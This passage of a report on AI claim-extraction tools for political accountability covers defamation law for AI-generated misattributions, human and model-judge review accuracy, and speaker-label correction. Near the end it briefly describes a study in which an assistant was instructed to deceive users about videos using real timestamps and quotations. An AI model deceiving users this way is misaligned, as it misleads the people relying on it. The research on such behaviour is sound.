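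This is a good reason to record that Chen repeated the rumour, but not to record that Chen accused the mayor. The entry should read "Chen repeated an allegation that the mayor took a bribe, and said that Chen had seen no evidence of it". "Chen claimed that the mayor took a bribe" is still false, however often Chen repeats the rumour. "Claimed" can also imply doubt. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026), a study of forecasts by language models, suggests that the models treat statements framed as "Russia claims" with scepticism. "Said" is more neutral for something a speaker does assert.

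The word "repeated" also describes people who quote an allegation to refute it. If a tool ranked politicians by how often they repeated the bribery rumour, the mayor's most active defender might come first. Each entry therefore needs to show whether the speaker endorsed the allegation, rejected it or took no clear position, and include the words that support that label.

Accuracy scores should also exclude allegations that a politician repeats without endorsing. If the rumour is false, Chen shouldn't lose points for a claim Chen never made. Chen also shouldn't gain points for correctly reporting that people were saying it, since that would let politicians improve their scores by passing on gossip.

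Some readers will still remember only "Chen", "mayor" and "bribe". The tool can reduce that risk by putting Chen's disclaimer and any official findings in the entry itself rather than behind a link. It can't remove the risk, because publishing the entry repeats the allegation. Defamation law has its own rules about repeating allegations.

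## When a false attribution is defamatory

*Defamation* is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A misattribution is always a false statement about a named person, but it often doesn't damage that person's reputation. If a council member says the city may have overpaid and a tool records the member as saying it did, the record is false, but few readers would think less of the member.

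Defamation law in the United States varies by state, within limits that the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment. Someone who sues generally has to prove five elements, and each raises a dispute when software writes the statement:

| Element | Main dispute when software writes the statement |
|---|---|
| False statement of fact | Would a reasonable reader take the output as fact, given the usual warnings that AI makes mistakes? |
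| Identifiable person | Has the software confused two people? |
| Publication | Did anyone besides the person suing read the output? |
| Harm | Did readers think less of the person, or did they discount what they read? |
| Fault | Whose knowledge or carelessness counts when no human chose the words? |

Publication is easier to prove against an accountability tool than against a chatbot. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so the person suing has to show that someone else received the false one, whereas an accountability tool shows the same record to every visitor. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware case about false chatbot answers, Judge Meghan Adams noted that courts presume somebody read an article in a circulated periodical. They would probably also presume that somebody read a record in a public database.

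### One record, two people harmed

Suppose a tool turns Chen's remark about the bribery rumour into "Chen accused the mayor of taking a bribe." Chen could sue over being falsely named as the accuser, and the mayor could sue over the bribery claim. If the mayor did take a bribe, the mayor has no case, but the record is still false about Chen.

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), described two ways an invented quotation can hurt its supposed speaker. It can contain a damaging falsehood about the speaker, such as an official's confession to a crime the official didn't commit. Or merely saying it can suggest a bad trait or attitude. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had made that up, it could have damaged Lennon's reputation whether or not the Beatles were more popular.

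Most harmful misattributions of political speech are like the Lennon example. "Baker wants to stop treating the water" makes Baker look unfit for office. The resignation demand that the New York Times wrongly attributed to Pierre Poilievre probably did him less harm, because party leaders often attack defectors in similar terms.

### When a changed quotation counts as false

In *Masson*, the writer Janet Malcolm had taped interviews with the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson and published an article about him. Masson sued, saying that she had altered or invented quotations. The Court held that deliberately changing someone's words is a knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters the meaning.

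In one disputed quotation, the article had Masson saying that he took his middle name because "it sounded better", but on tape he said that he "just liked" it. The Court thought the difference immaterial. Another quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo", a phrase missing from the tapes. The Court thought a jury could find that this meant something materially different from what he had said.

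By this standard, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" is probably legally harmless, though an exact-match check would reject it. Dropping "no" from Chen's "I've seen no evidence of that" would clearly be a material change.

The U.S. Supreme Court also considered context, noting that nothing in the article warned readers that the quotations might not be Masson's own words, and that the magazine had a reputation for careful fact-checking. Accountability tools invite the same kind of trust, and there is less excuse when they alter words. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Can't Recklessly Alter Quotes, High Court Says*, Justice Kennedy wrote that conversations cannot "be reconstructed with complete accuracy", but software with a transcript can copy the words.

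Masson still lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a later jury found some of the quotations false and one of them defamatory, but decided that Malcolm had not written them with the recklessness that libel requires.

Courts give paraphrases more leeway. In *Time, Inc. v. Pape* (1971), Time magazine summarized a government report on police brutality without making clear that the acts it described were only alleged. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because the report was ambiguous and Time's reading was rational. But the Court warned publishers not to treat the word "alleged" as superfluous. If a tool published "Chen accused the mayor", that statement would be harder to defend than Time's summary, because Chen's disclaimer leaves little room for that reading.

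### Politicians and private people

L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the New York Times over an advertisement that contained errors about how the police had treated civil rights protesters. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that public officials who sue over statements about their official conduct must prove *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice doesn't require ill will.

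Later rulings extended the requirement to other public figures and explained that recklessness means publishing a statement despite serious doubts about it. The evidence must also be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

In *Sullivan*, the Times had news stories in its own files that contradicted the advertisement. The Court said this didn't prove that the paper knew the advertisement was false, because the knowledge had to belong to the people responsible for publishing it. By the same reasoning, a recording in a tool's archive that disproves an attribution wouldn't show that the tool's operator knew the attribution was false.

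Private people have less to prove than public officials. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states can let them recover compensation for actual harm by proving negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Chen and the mayor are public officials, but a contractor Chen mentions or a resident who speaks once at a meeting may not be. The operator of a tool built to track politicians may therefore face the greatest legal risk from errors about private people.

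### Verdicts, jokes and reliability scores

Publishers sometimes defend a damaging statement as opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a newspaper column suggested that a high-school wrestling coach lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The Supreme Court held that labeling a statement as opinion does not automatically protect it, since "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". Such a statement can still be defamatory if it expresses or implies a fact that someone could prove false.

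*Milkovich* preserved protection for parody, hyperbole and other language that no reasonable reader would take as stating facts. If Baker had sarcastically called a colleague "our resident bank robber", the colleague would have no case against Baker. But if a tool recorded this as "Baker said that the colleague robs banks", Baker's sarcasm wouldn't protect the record, because it would present the joke as a serious accusation.

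A verdict such as "Baker's claim is false" contains two factual statements, that Baker made the claim and that it is wrong. Writing that Baker *lied* adds a third, that Baker knew it was wrong. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is suing Fox News because a host said Newsom had lied about a phone call with President Trump. In April 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case and found it conceivable that the accusation was not protected opinion (*Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC*, 2026).

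Reliability scores like those that Forethought proposes are harder to classify. A score of 40 out of 100 looks like an opinion, and a tool can strengthen that defence by publishing its formula and the claims behind the score. But under *Milkovich*, an opinion can still imply a false fact if its stated basis is wrong or incomplete. If three of the ten claims behind Baker's score were actually Chen's, publishing them would make it easier for Baker to prove the error.

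### Repeating someone else's accusation

A publisher who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who made it, even if the publisher names the source. Under this *repetition rule*, "Chen said so" is not a full defence against the mayor. On its own, the rule would make political reporting very risky, so American law has exceptions.

The most useful one here is the *fair report privilege*. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, extends it to reports of official proceedings and of public meetings on matters of public concern. The report must be "accurate and complete or a fair abridgement" of what happened. The accusation itself doesn't have to be true. For a council meeting, the mayor's case may therefore turn on how accurately the tool recorded what Chen said:

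| Record | The named speaker's complaint | The mayor's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| "Chen accused the mayor of taking a bribe." | Strong on falsity, because Chen made no accusation. | The privilege probably fails, because the report is inaccurate. |
| "Chen said people keep saying that the mayor took a bribe." | Weaker, though the record omits Chen's disclaimer. | The privilege is in doubt, because the omission makes the accusation look stronger. |
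| "Chen repeated an allegation that the mayor took a bribe, and said that Chen had seen no evidence of it." | None, because the record is accurate. | The privilege probably applies. |
| The same record with Baker's name in place of Chen's. | Baker could complain of a false attribution. | The privilege may survive, because the record describes the accusation correctly. |

Even without the privilege, the mayor would have to prove actual malice, and the tool's fact-checking could supply the evidence. If the tool rates the bribery claim "unsupported" but publishes it anyway, its operator had reason to doubt the claim. A rating of "false" would be stronger evidence that the operator knew the claim was false. But courts read a publication as a whole, so they would also consider that the rating discourages readers from believing the accusation.

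The fair report privilege varies by state and might not cover a podcast or a private interview. A publisher could then claim *neutral reportage*, a privilege that a federal appeals court recognized in *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977). It protects accurate and disinterested reports of serious charges made by a responsible and prominent source against a public figure, even if the reporter doubts the charges. It wouldn't protect "Chen accused the mayor" either, because that statement is inaccurate.

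Many courts have not accepted neutral reportage, and the Supreme Court has never adopted it. In *Norton v. Glenn* (2004), a local newspaper had reported a borough council member's accusations against the council president and the mayor, and Pennsylvania's highest court rejected the privilege. A tool that covers politicians in many states can't safely depend on it.

### Lawsuits over statements by AI

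*Walters v. OpenAI* is the leading American ruling based on evidence from both sides. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and ChatGPT falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the group. In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) sets out these grounds with long quotations from the order.

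The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and established within 90 minutes that it had done so again. Walters also failed to prove negligence or actual malice, and conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

The reasoning about readers doesn't apply well to an accountability tool. Someone who looks up Chen's record probably doesn't know how often the tool is wrong and has no particular reason to distrust the entry. AEI (2025), a think tank, argues that someone defamed by a ChatGPT answer has a better chance of winning a suit against a newspaper that prints the answer than against the company that makes ChatGPT. The operator of an accountability tool is in much the same position as the newspaper, because it publishes a model's output as a record.

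Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two AI companies. He settled with Meta in August 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to The Daily Upside (2025). His suit against Google lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and a fictitious criminal record. In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss it. At that stage, Delaware courts consider only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone.

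Starbuck's strongest allegation is that he had warned Google. He wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. His complaint also relies on output from Google's AI, according to which the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and its makers had deliberately biased it. Google objected that Starbuck couldn't call the AI unreliable and then rely on its answers. The judge left the question for later, but such answers are weak evidence, because a model can make up facts about its own design as easily as it can about Starbuck.

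Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a similar case in a federal court in Illinois. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". He alleges that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. If he is right, Google's summaries misattributed a false statement about him to Wikipedia. Part of the case survived a motion to dismiss in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements had continued for more than a year after he complained.

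Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may find it easier to prove harm. It alleges in its complaint that a Google AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company wants more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. The decision didn't address whether the statement was defamatory.

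The lawsuits whose facts most resemble a claim-extraction error come from Sergii Grybniak, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of fraud. A court found that he had sold unregistered securities but made no finding of fraud, and he settled without admitting the allegations. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), he is suing Google and X over AI summaries that presented the SEC's fraud accusation as a federal court's finding.

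Those were the eighth and ninth American suits over allegedly defamatory AI output, by the blog's count in June 2026. The blog contrasts them with the earlier *Battle v. Microsoft*, in which the software merged information about two people with similar names. An accountability tool could make either error, by reporting an allegation as a finding or combining two politicians' records. None of the suits described here concerns software that extracted claims from a recording.

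### Does a known error rate prove fault?

The operator of an accountability tool usually knows that some of its records are false. Suppose a tool names the wrong speaker for 0.6% of claims, the rate implied by the tests of GPT-5.2-chat on meeting transcripts. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong name in a debate with 700 claims is:

1 − 0.994⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.985

Actual malice concerns the particular statement that someone sues over. For any one record, the operator would be 99.4% sure that it had named the right speaker, even while being 98.5% sure that at least one record was false. A critic could argue that publishing anyway is at least reckless, but newspapers also know that they will print some errors this year, and nobody concludes that each error was a lie.

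Walters made a version of this argument when he said OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would invent facts. The court replied that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise, OpenAI would be liable for every error however careful it had been, which would be strict liability, not negligence.

A general error rate is therefore weak evidence of fault, but knowledge of a more specific problem is much stronger evidence. If the tool's software gives only a 55% chance that Chen was the speaker, or if the operator knows that it regularly confuses Chen's voice with Baker's, there is reason to doubt this particular record. An operator might respond by not measuring confidence at all. The Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can be evidence of actual malice, although failing to investigate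 usually isn't.

Private people need to prove only negligence, so the cost of checking matters more. A formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an accident case, treats someone as negligent for skipping a precaution if:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a record has a 0.6% chance of naming the wrong speaker, and a two-minute check against the recording would catch the error for $1, the check is worth doing when the expected loss from a false record exceeds about $167. A false accusation of bribery would probably exceed that threshold, while a mistake about who seconded a motion would not. If one record in eight were wrong, as in the Edinburgh study of political tweets, the threshold would fall to $8.

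Defamation courts more often ask what a reasonable publisher would have done than apply this formula. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. Someone suing the operator of an accountability tool could, because newsrooms have established ways of checking quotations and Hearst already trains reporters to check its meeting tool against the source. Goldman notes that relying on industry standards favours large companies, which help to set them, and can disadvantage smaller ones.

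### Warnings, open methods and corrections

Warnings helped OpenAI because the court had evidence of what Riehl saw and how he understood it. In *Starbuck*, the complaint didn't mention any warning, so the judge would not assume that users had seen one. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge in Keene's case also treated the presence of a warning as a disputed fact. Goldman observes that if standard warnings were always enough, these lawsuits would be pointless.

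A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is a particularly weak defence for an accountability tool, because readers are meant to judge politicians by its records. The notice may also be missing from a shared screenshot. A specific label such as "Speaker uncertain: Baker or Chen" works better in one respect, because it may be true and gives readers a reason not to blame either person. But the label is also evidence that the operator had doubts, which would count against the operator if a later summary dropped the label and named Chen.

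Publishing the method and a link to the recording lets readers find errors and may show that the operator took care, but it doesn't make a false record true. A court might doubt that many readers would follow the link, especially if the headline gives them no reason to.

Quickly correcting a false attribution can limit damages and provide evidence of good faith, but it can't undo the original publication. Judge Adams noted that refusing to retract a false statement can support an inference of actual malice. Walters couldn't recover punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

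Notice matters most for statements made after the company receives it. In *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, on Reason's site, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that an AI company could be liable even under the actual malice standard if it learns that its software keeps producing a specific falsehood and doesn't take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it. He also thinks private people should be able to recover proven losses caused by negligent design.

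The effect of notice is less clear for a stored record. American courts generally judge actual malice at the time of publication, and most treat a web page that stays online as a single publication. An operator who publishes a false record on Monday and learns of the error on Friday may therefore not have published it with actual malice. But if the software then builds a new summary or score from that record, this is probably a new publication, made after the operator knew of the error, so a correction has to reach everything the tool derives from the record.

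### England, Germany and data protection

English law puts more weight on harm and less on fault. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is not defamatory unless it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the person's reputation. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the statement's actual or likely effects, not only on how damaging the words sound. A false record that a dozen people saw before the tool removed it might therefore not be defamatory.

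A politician who passes that test is better off in England than in the United States. English law has no actual malice requirement, and the publisher has to prove that the statement is true. A publisher can instead show that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, which may be difficult if nobody checked the record first. Fair and accurate reports of council meetings are privileged in England too, but a publisher can lose that privilege by refusing a reasonable request to publish an explanation or contradiction.

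A Munich court ruled against Google after AI Overviews confused two German publishers with other companies and linked them to dubious business practices (*Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*). Google left the statements up after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals. The court ordered Google to remove the statements and prevent comparable ones (London Freelance Branch, *Google is liable as publisher of 'AI' output*). Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling*, 2026).

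European data-protection law may suit misattribution better than defamation law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. They don't have to prove fault or damage to their reputation. If a record dropped the word "may" from a council member's statement, the member would probably have no defamation case but could ask for a correction. Someone who disputes a record's accuracy can also ask the organization to restrict use of the record while checking it.

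EU countries must reconcile these rights with freedom of expression, and their exemptions for journalism could cover an accountability tool. Correction is harder when the dispute is about meaning. If Baker says that a remark was sarcastic and the recording supports either reading, nobody can say which version is accurate.

### What courts have yet to decide

The rulings in *Walters*, *Starbuck* and Keene's case come from trial courts, so other courts don't have to follow them. In *Starbuck*, Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't have to decide the point.

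Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for material that other people provide. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), legal scholars discuss why it doesn't protect AI-generated content. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh quotes the tort scholar as agreeing that companies offering language models are substantially more exposed to liability than traditional internet platforms. An accountability tool combines both kinds of material, because its transcripts are other people's words and the claims it extracts from them are its own. The claims are therefore harder to defend under Section 230, though a speech recognizer's mistakes may put even the transcript's protection in doubt.

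The hardest question may be how to prove actual malice when no person read the record before publication. A public figure has to show that the people responsible for the statement knew it was false or had serious doubts about its truth. Judge Adams found little case law on how this applies to AI and left open whether Google's legal department could count as responsible. If courts look only for a person who doubted the particular record, an operator who publishes everything automatically could be safer than one who employs a reviewer, because the reviewer's doubts would be evidence. Courts could avoid this by treating the decision to publish serious accusations without review as reckless in itself, but *Walters* gives little support for that.

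## How well people and models catch misattributions

An operator can have a person or another model check each claim before publishing it. How much this helps depends on how often the checkers make mistakes.

### How often reporters misquote people

Since 1936, researchers have measured newspaper accuracy by sending stories to the people quoted or cited in them and asking them to list errors. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) compares an American survey that Maier published in 2005 with a newer Swiss one. Sources reported a misquotation in 21.0% of 3,287 American stories and 26.5% of 504 Swiss ones. They also reported distorted quotations in 21.3% of the American stories and 28.0% of the Swiss ones. They considered most misquotations fairly minor, with average ratings of 3.0 in the American survey and 2.5 in the Swiss one on a scale from 1 (minor)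 to 7 (major).

These are rates per story, and a story can quote someone several times. If each American story had three quotations, all equally likely to be wrong, the error rate per quotation would be:

1 − 0.79^(1/3) ≈ 7.6%

The true rate could be lower, because the sources relied on memory instead of recordings, and some may have forgotten their exact words or regretted them. When they found errors, they blamed the reporter's lack of understanding in about a quarter of the stories and misinformation they had given the reporter in less than 2%. About half of the Swiss sources never replied, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. On the other hand, Porlezza and colleagues cite an older study in which sources were less critical of reporters they knew.

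Public broadcasters found a significant problem with a quotation in 12% of AI assistants' answers, which is lower than the American rate. The two figures don't show that assistants quote people more accurately than reporters do, because the broadcasters' journalists checked the quotations against the cited sources and counted only significant problems.

Porlezza and Russ-Mohl report that sources in the American survey found factual errors in nearly half the stories, and in 61% when statements the sources considered misleading are included. Seven earlier surveys found errors in 41 to 60% of stories, according to a table by Maier that Stray reproduces. Porlezza and colleagues list no error type that covers words attributed to the wrong person, so these surveys provide no human baseline for that mistake.

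### Reading the claim before the source

A reviewer who reads a claim before following its link to the recording already has an interpretation in mind. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much reading order matters when people shop online. They showed 278 people descriptions of four products, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews. Half saw the summary first and half saw the reviews first. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted.

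Participants rated each product out of five at every stage. The influence of a summary was the change in rating just after they read it, counted as positive if the rating moved in the summary's direction. For someone whose previous rating was average, the published coefficients imply these changes:

| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
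| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Negative summaries may have had more influence partly because people had just read the seller's description, which left more room for their opinion to fall than to rise. If the same is true of claims about politicians, a reviewer who first reads "Chen accused the mayor of taking a bribe" will be more likely to hear an accusation in the recording.

The actual reviews changed people's ratings by about the same amount whether they came before or after the summaries, so listening to a recording after reading the claim should still help. But participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so a reviewer's assurance that the claim had no effect is weak evidence. The effect of order could also be larger or smaller when people judge who said what than when they rate a camera or a dog leash.

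People who see an accurate account first can still be misled by a false one. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. A reviewer who attends a council meeting and checks the extracted claims from memory the next day is in a similar position, and one who supports a particular party may be more easily misled by some errors than by others.

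Having people look for errors and showing them footage from the officer's body camera largely countered the effect. A tool can do the same by asking reviewers what is wrong with a claim instead of whether it looks right, and by playing the recording during the review.

Other evidence suggests that a misleading written summary causes fewer false memories than a misleading conversation. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, people who discussed an event with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Those who read a misleading summary had slightly more than people who received accurate information or none, but the difference could have been due to chance. A reviewer who asks an AI assistant to explain a doubtful claim could therefore become more confident in a false record than one who only reads the claim.

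### Using a model as the judge

Models can check every claim at little cost, but they find some errors much more easily than others. In the study of Llama 3.3's summaries described earlier, Ramnath and colleagues sorted the errors into ten types. Full-time annotators with experience of dialogue summaries checked every summary for all ten. Two people made each decision, marked the faulty sentences and wrote down their reasons, and the researchers settled disagreements.

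The researchers then had four models look for the same errors, using a separate prompt with examples for each type. They scored the models by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of faulty summaries flagged + share of sound summaries passed) / 2

A judge that guesses scores 50%.

| Error | What the summary does | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Qwen2.5 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
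| Speaker misattribution | Gives one speaker's words to another | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Wrong turn sequence | Puts turns in the wrong order | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
| Missed turn | Leaves a turn out | 82.9% | 60.3% | 64.3% | 54.8% |
| Viewpoint distortion | Presents a speaker's claim as fact | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
| Wrong linking | Connects details that don't belong together | 68.8% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
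| Changed meaning | Exaggerates, misreads or turns a question into a statement | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Extrinsic conversation | Adds something nobody said | 62.8% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| Extrinsic context | Adds an outside explanation | 72.9% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 63.5% |

The researchers didn't test the models on the other two types. One is an assumption about a speaker's identity, such as gender, which none of the summaries contained. The other is the omission of any detail, and 73% of the summaries left something out. The researchers considered it unrealistically harsh to count every omission as an error, because a summary generally needs only the key points.

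Every judge did about as well as guessing on changed meaning. This type includes many of the errors an accountability tool most needs to catch, such as recording Baker's question "Was it illegal?" as a statement that the loan was illegal, or exaggerating Adams's doubts. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accepted changes that the human annotators rejected. If so, some of the gap reflects the annotators' stricter standard.

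A judge that scores 73% on speaker misattribution can still flag far more correct claims than misattributed ones. If 10 claims in 1,000 name the wrong speaker, and the judge flags 73% of those and passes 73% of the correct claims, it will flag about seven misattributed claims and 267 correct ones. A person who checks only the flagged claims has 274 to review instead of 1,000, but will miss about three misattributions.

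All the conversations were between one person and an AI assistant, so a judge only had to distinguish a person making requests from an assistant answering them. A judge would probably do worse on a council meeting, where twenty people may speak in much the same way about the same budget. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

More detailed instructions bring limited gains. When Ramnath and colleagues asked the models to find unsupported or contradictory content of any kind, replacing a short definition with their list of error types raised Claude's score from 65.4% to 68.4% but lowered Llama's from 64.4% to 61.0%. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a checklist for judging summaries that covers most of the errors in this field. A judge using it checks whether the summary attributes each statement to the right participant, keeps conditions and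 qualifiers, and presents jokes, sarcasm and quoted remarks as such. One round of revisions to the checklist cut the share of consistent summaries that passed from 78.4% to 54.9%. A developer who adds questions to make a judge stricter therefore needs to measure how many more correct claims it rejects.

A second check on suspected errors can remove many false alarms. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI systems that write medical notes, searched for each kind of error separately and then passed every suspected error to a verification panel. The panel upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications and 6.1% of the 1,284 suspected omissions. In published audits, human reviewers attributed a much larger share of errors to omission, so either the panel dismissed too many omissions or the reviewers reported too many.

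Human labels aren't always more accurate than a model's. For *Explicit, Not Longer*, a person labelled 50 stored notes by how firmly each presented a claim, and a model judge disagreed on seven. In five of those, the person had marked the claim absent although the note contained it. When a reviewer overrules a model, someone should recheck the source before assuming the reviewer is right.

### Correcting speaker labels during the meeting

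People in a meeting usually know who just spoke, but someone reviewing it later may not. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* describes a system that lets participants correct speaker labels during the meeting. Each participant first gives a name and a few seconds of speech. After every ten utterances, the system displays a short summary of who said what. If the summary credits Baker with a point that Adams made, for example, anyone can say the system's wake word and explain the mistake. A language model then finds the passage and changes its label. If the passage lasts between 5 and 20 seconds, the system also saves it as another sample of Adams's voice.

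The developers tested this on recordings of 16 office meetings with three or four speakers. They also added a step that splits passages in which the speech recognizer has run several people together. This table shows how much speech each version assigned to the wrong speaker, as a share of speaking time:

| Version | Speech under the wrong name |
|---|---|
| Original live system | 22.05% |
| With splitting, no corrections | 17.33% |
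| With splitting and corrected labels | 17.67% |
| With splitting and new voice samples | 12.55% |
| With splitting, corrected labels and new voice samples | 10.43% |

The full system cut speaker errors by 53% and reduced the diarization error rate from 36.32% to 24.70%. Changing the labels did not lower the error rate by itself, and the rate was slightly lower with splitting alone. Most of the benefit came from the new voice samples, which helped the system recognize the same people later in the meeting. An accountability tool could use confirmed passages in the same way to improve its voiceprints of council members, but a mistaken correction would then cause errors in later passages too.

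For these results, GPT-4o simulated the participants. It compared each summary with the true transcript and wrote a correction about every 105 seconds. When the developers checked its corrections for eight other meetings by hand, 78.9% were accurate. Real participants have no true transcript to consult and are busy with the meeting. In three live trials, three of the developers made 13 corrections, which took up 7.8% of the time, and the prototype detected only nine of them.

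In the simulation, speaker errors fell by 53% when GPT-4o worked from summaries averaging 38 words and by 49% when it worked from the full 153 words of conversation. A person might not do as well with the summaries, because a false one could distort their memory of what was said. The scoring excluded overlapping speech, so the results don't show whether the system would help with a remark like Adams's "Exactly".

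Council members are unlikely to interrupt a public session every two minutes, but a clerk could make the corrections on a screen. Members have reasons to attribute an embarrassing remark to someone else, so a tool that lets members request corrections should keep the original label, record who asked for the change and compare the voice before accepting it.

### What different review designs catch

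The table below compares five kinds of review, which an operator can combine. No published experiment appears to have compared them on political speech, so its assessments are judgements based on the evidence above and on how each kind of review works.

| Design | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer hears the source before seeing the claim | Dropped hedges, sarcasm, quoted views recorded as the speaker's own | Context outside the passage, confusion between unfamiliar voices |
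| A second reader works without seeing the first one's answer | Careless slips, remarks with more than one plausible reading | Mistakes that both readers make |
| A model from another developer judges the claim | Names that contradict the transcript, invented remarks | Errors in the transcript, changes in strength or tone |
| The claim links to its source span, with audio | Misheard words, wrong voices, missed sarcasm | Everything, if nobody follows the link |
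| The operator asks the speaker | Wrong speakers, misheard words, missed jokes | Errors that flatter the speaker |

A reviewer who starts with the source of Chen's remark would listen to the exchange and write down who said what, and how firmly, before opening the tool's record. This takes longer than approving a claim on a screen, so an operator might reserve it for serious allegations. The tool still chooses the passage, so the clip should include the surrounding turns. If it starts at "the mayor took a bribe", even a careful reviewer will hear an accusation.

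A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different things. If each misses a share *m* of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

With *m* at 30%, both readers miss 9% of the errors if their misses are uncorrelated and 19.5% if the correlation is 0.5. The correlation would probably rise if the second reader saw the first one's answer, or if both worked from the same faulty transcript. If the readers still disagree after listening again, there is good reason for the tool to abstain.

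The same formula applies to a model judge. Ramnath and colleagues cite research in which models favoured text they had written themselves, so a judge from another developer is a sensible choice. But a judge that receives only the transcript can't detect that the speech recognizer dropped Chen's "no". Even with the audio, it may misjudge tone, because models that accept sound have often mistaken sincere remarks for sarcasm. Showing the judge one claim beside the exact words it came from may help, because GPT-5.4-mini was fairly good at comparing the certainty of two sentences when it was tested in the study of scientific and medical rewriting.

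A link to the audio is easy to include and lets anyone check a record, but many readers won't use it. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw AI summaries were less likely to click on the links that followed. The New York Times reporter who published the invented Poilievre quotation had a link to the video. A precise reference can also make a false claim look well supported. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an assistant that researchers instructed to deceive people about videos by citing real timestamps and quotations but drawing wrong conclusions from them. An extraction model can do the same by accident.

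Speakers know what they meant, but they have a stake in how their words are recorded. Chen would quickly object to "Chen accused the mayor", while Adams might not correct a record that made a vague remark sound decisive. A speaker's denial is a reason to check the recording, which should settle the matter if it can.

A record can be wrong even if nobody has complained about it. Slate describes a later study by Maier in which sources found factual errors in 1,220 newspaper stories. Only 130 sources said they had asked for a correction, and the newspapers printed four corrections in response. An operator who wants speakers to catch errors therefore has to send them the claims, preferably before publication, and act on the replies.

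## What tests a tool should pass before it publishes

Human reviewers and model judges both miss errors, so an operator has to decide how many false records it will accept, and of what kind. An accountability tool should meet four requirements before it publishes claims under people's names:

1. Its developer scores whole attributed claims, not words or seconds, and counts a claim as correct only if every part of it is correct.
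2. The developer weights each error by the harm it could do.
3. The developer reports results for hard cases, such as sarcasm and quotation, separately from the rest.
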